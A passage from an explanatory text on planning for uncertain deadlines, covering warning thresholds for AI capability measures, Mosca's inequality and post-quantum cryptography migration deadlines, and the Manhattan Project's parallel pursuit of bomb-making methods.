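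Lowering the threshold gives the group more time to respond but causes more false alarms. If a response takes few resources and is easy to undo, such as drafting a plan or asking staff to learn a new skill, the group can set a low threshold. Closing a ten-year training programme should require stronger evidence, because nobody can get the lost years back. The group should also use at least two measures from different sources, in case one stops being published or no longer reflects what AI can do in practice.

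### Quantum computers and encryption

People who protect secrets also have to plan around an uncertain date. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic. Replacements called post-quantum cryptography exist, but organisations need years to install them.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems meant to keep information secret for a long time need to change soonest. The rule that bears Mosca's name says that an organisation has a problem if:

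x + y > z

Here x is how many years the information must stay secret, y is how many years the organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z is how many years remain until someone has a quantum computer that can break the current encryption. The secrecy period counts because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. A message sent on the last day before the replacement is complete, y years from now, must stay secret for another x years.

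Nobody knows z, so the useful quantity is the probability that z is less than x + y. Imagine a security officer who gives a code-breaking machine a 30% chance of arriving within five years, 60% within ten and 80% within fifteen. The organisation needs five years to change its encryption. If a spy records its messages, the chances that the spy can read them while they still matter are:

| Years the message must stay secret | Sent today | Sent just before the change |
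|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |

Changing faster would lower the figures in the last column, but it can't protect messages that spies have already recorded.

Using only the median date would be misleading. If the probability rises evenly between those points, the officer's median is a little over eight years. Three-year secrets and a five-year change add up to eight, so the organisation appears just safe under the inequality, even though it has a 48% chance of a problem.

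Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or approved a piece of software, usually need to stay secure for a shorter time. A forger needs a working machine while people still trust the old signature, so recording a signature today doesn't help if it expires before such a machine exists. The main comparison for signatures is therefore between y and z.

The American deadlines follow the same order. President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) requires federal agencies to use post-quantum methods in their most important systems, for exchanging keys by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. It leaves out national security systems, which have their own reporting process. It also calls for a rule that would require many government contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

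In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), its final timetable for replacing encryption methods that quantum computers could break. NIST will deprecate the two main families of vulnerable encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will disallow all vulnerable public-key methods after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

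Other deadlines are as early or earlier. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists Australia as aiming to finish its transition by 2030. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have milestones for critical government systems between 2028 and 2030, and that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish in 2029. NIST says the federal deadlines "leave little margin".

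The American deadlines may leave no spare time. Coker reports warnings from Microsoft and others that a code-breaking machine could appear within five years. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Aaronson Warns* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in April that hardware experts now expected one by around 2029, which would be before the deadlines. Even a machine that arrived much later could do damage. If a message sent with the old encryption in December 2030 must stay secret for ten years, it is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before the end of 2040. This is why NIST tells agencies to start with their most sensitive and longest-lived data.

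### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb had to succeed in time to affect the Second World War, and ideally before Germany had a bomb, but nobody knew when that deadline would fall. In March 1942 President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, that time was "very much of the essence".

By that spring the project's scientists had five ways of making material for a bomb. Three separated the useful kind of uranium from the rest, using gas diffusion, centrifuges or electromagnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors, with either graphite or heavy water to control the reaction. Without a deadline, the government could have tested each method on a small scale and then built a factory for the best. But nobody knew which would be fastest, and in May the scientific leaders recommended pursuing all five.

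A deadline makes this kind of duplication worth paying for. Suppose four methods each take three years and have a 40% chance of working, independently of the others. If only three years are available, trying one method gives a 40% chance of success and trying all four at once gives 87%. With twelve years, the government could reach the same 87% by trying them one after another and stopping at the first success, paying for 2.2 methods on average instead of four. The gain from trying several at once would be smaller if one obstacle, such as a shortage of uranium, could block them all.

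The Manhattan Project narrowed its choices as evidence came in, dropping centrifuges and reducing heavy water to a backup by the end of 1942. But it also started building full-size plants for the remaining methods before smaller plants had shown that those methods would work. When gas diffusion ran into trouble, the project added another method in 1944, and in 1945 several of the uranium plants worked in sequence, each enriching the material further for the next. Pursuing both uranium and plutonium also helped. In 1944 scientists found that plutonium wouldn't work in the simplest bomb design, so they developed a different one for it and kept the simple design for uranium. The United States used one bomb of each kind in August 1945.

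Germany had surrendered in May, so the bomb came too late to use against the enemy that had prompted the hurry. The German army had applied the same test in 1942. It judged that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which stayed small.
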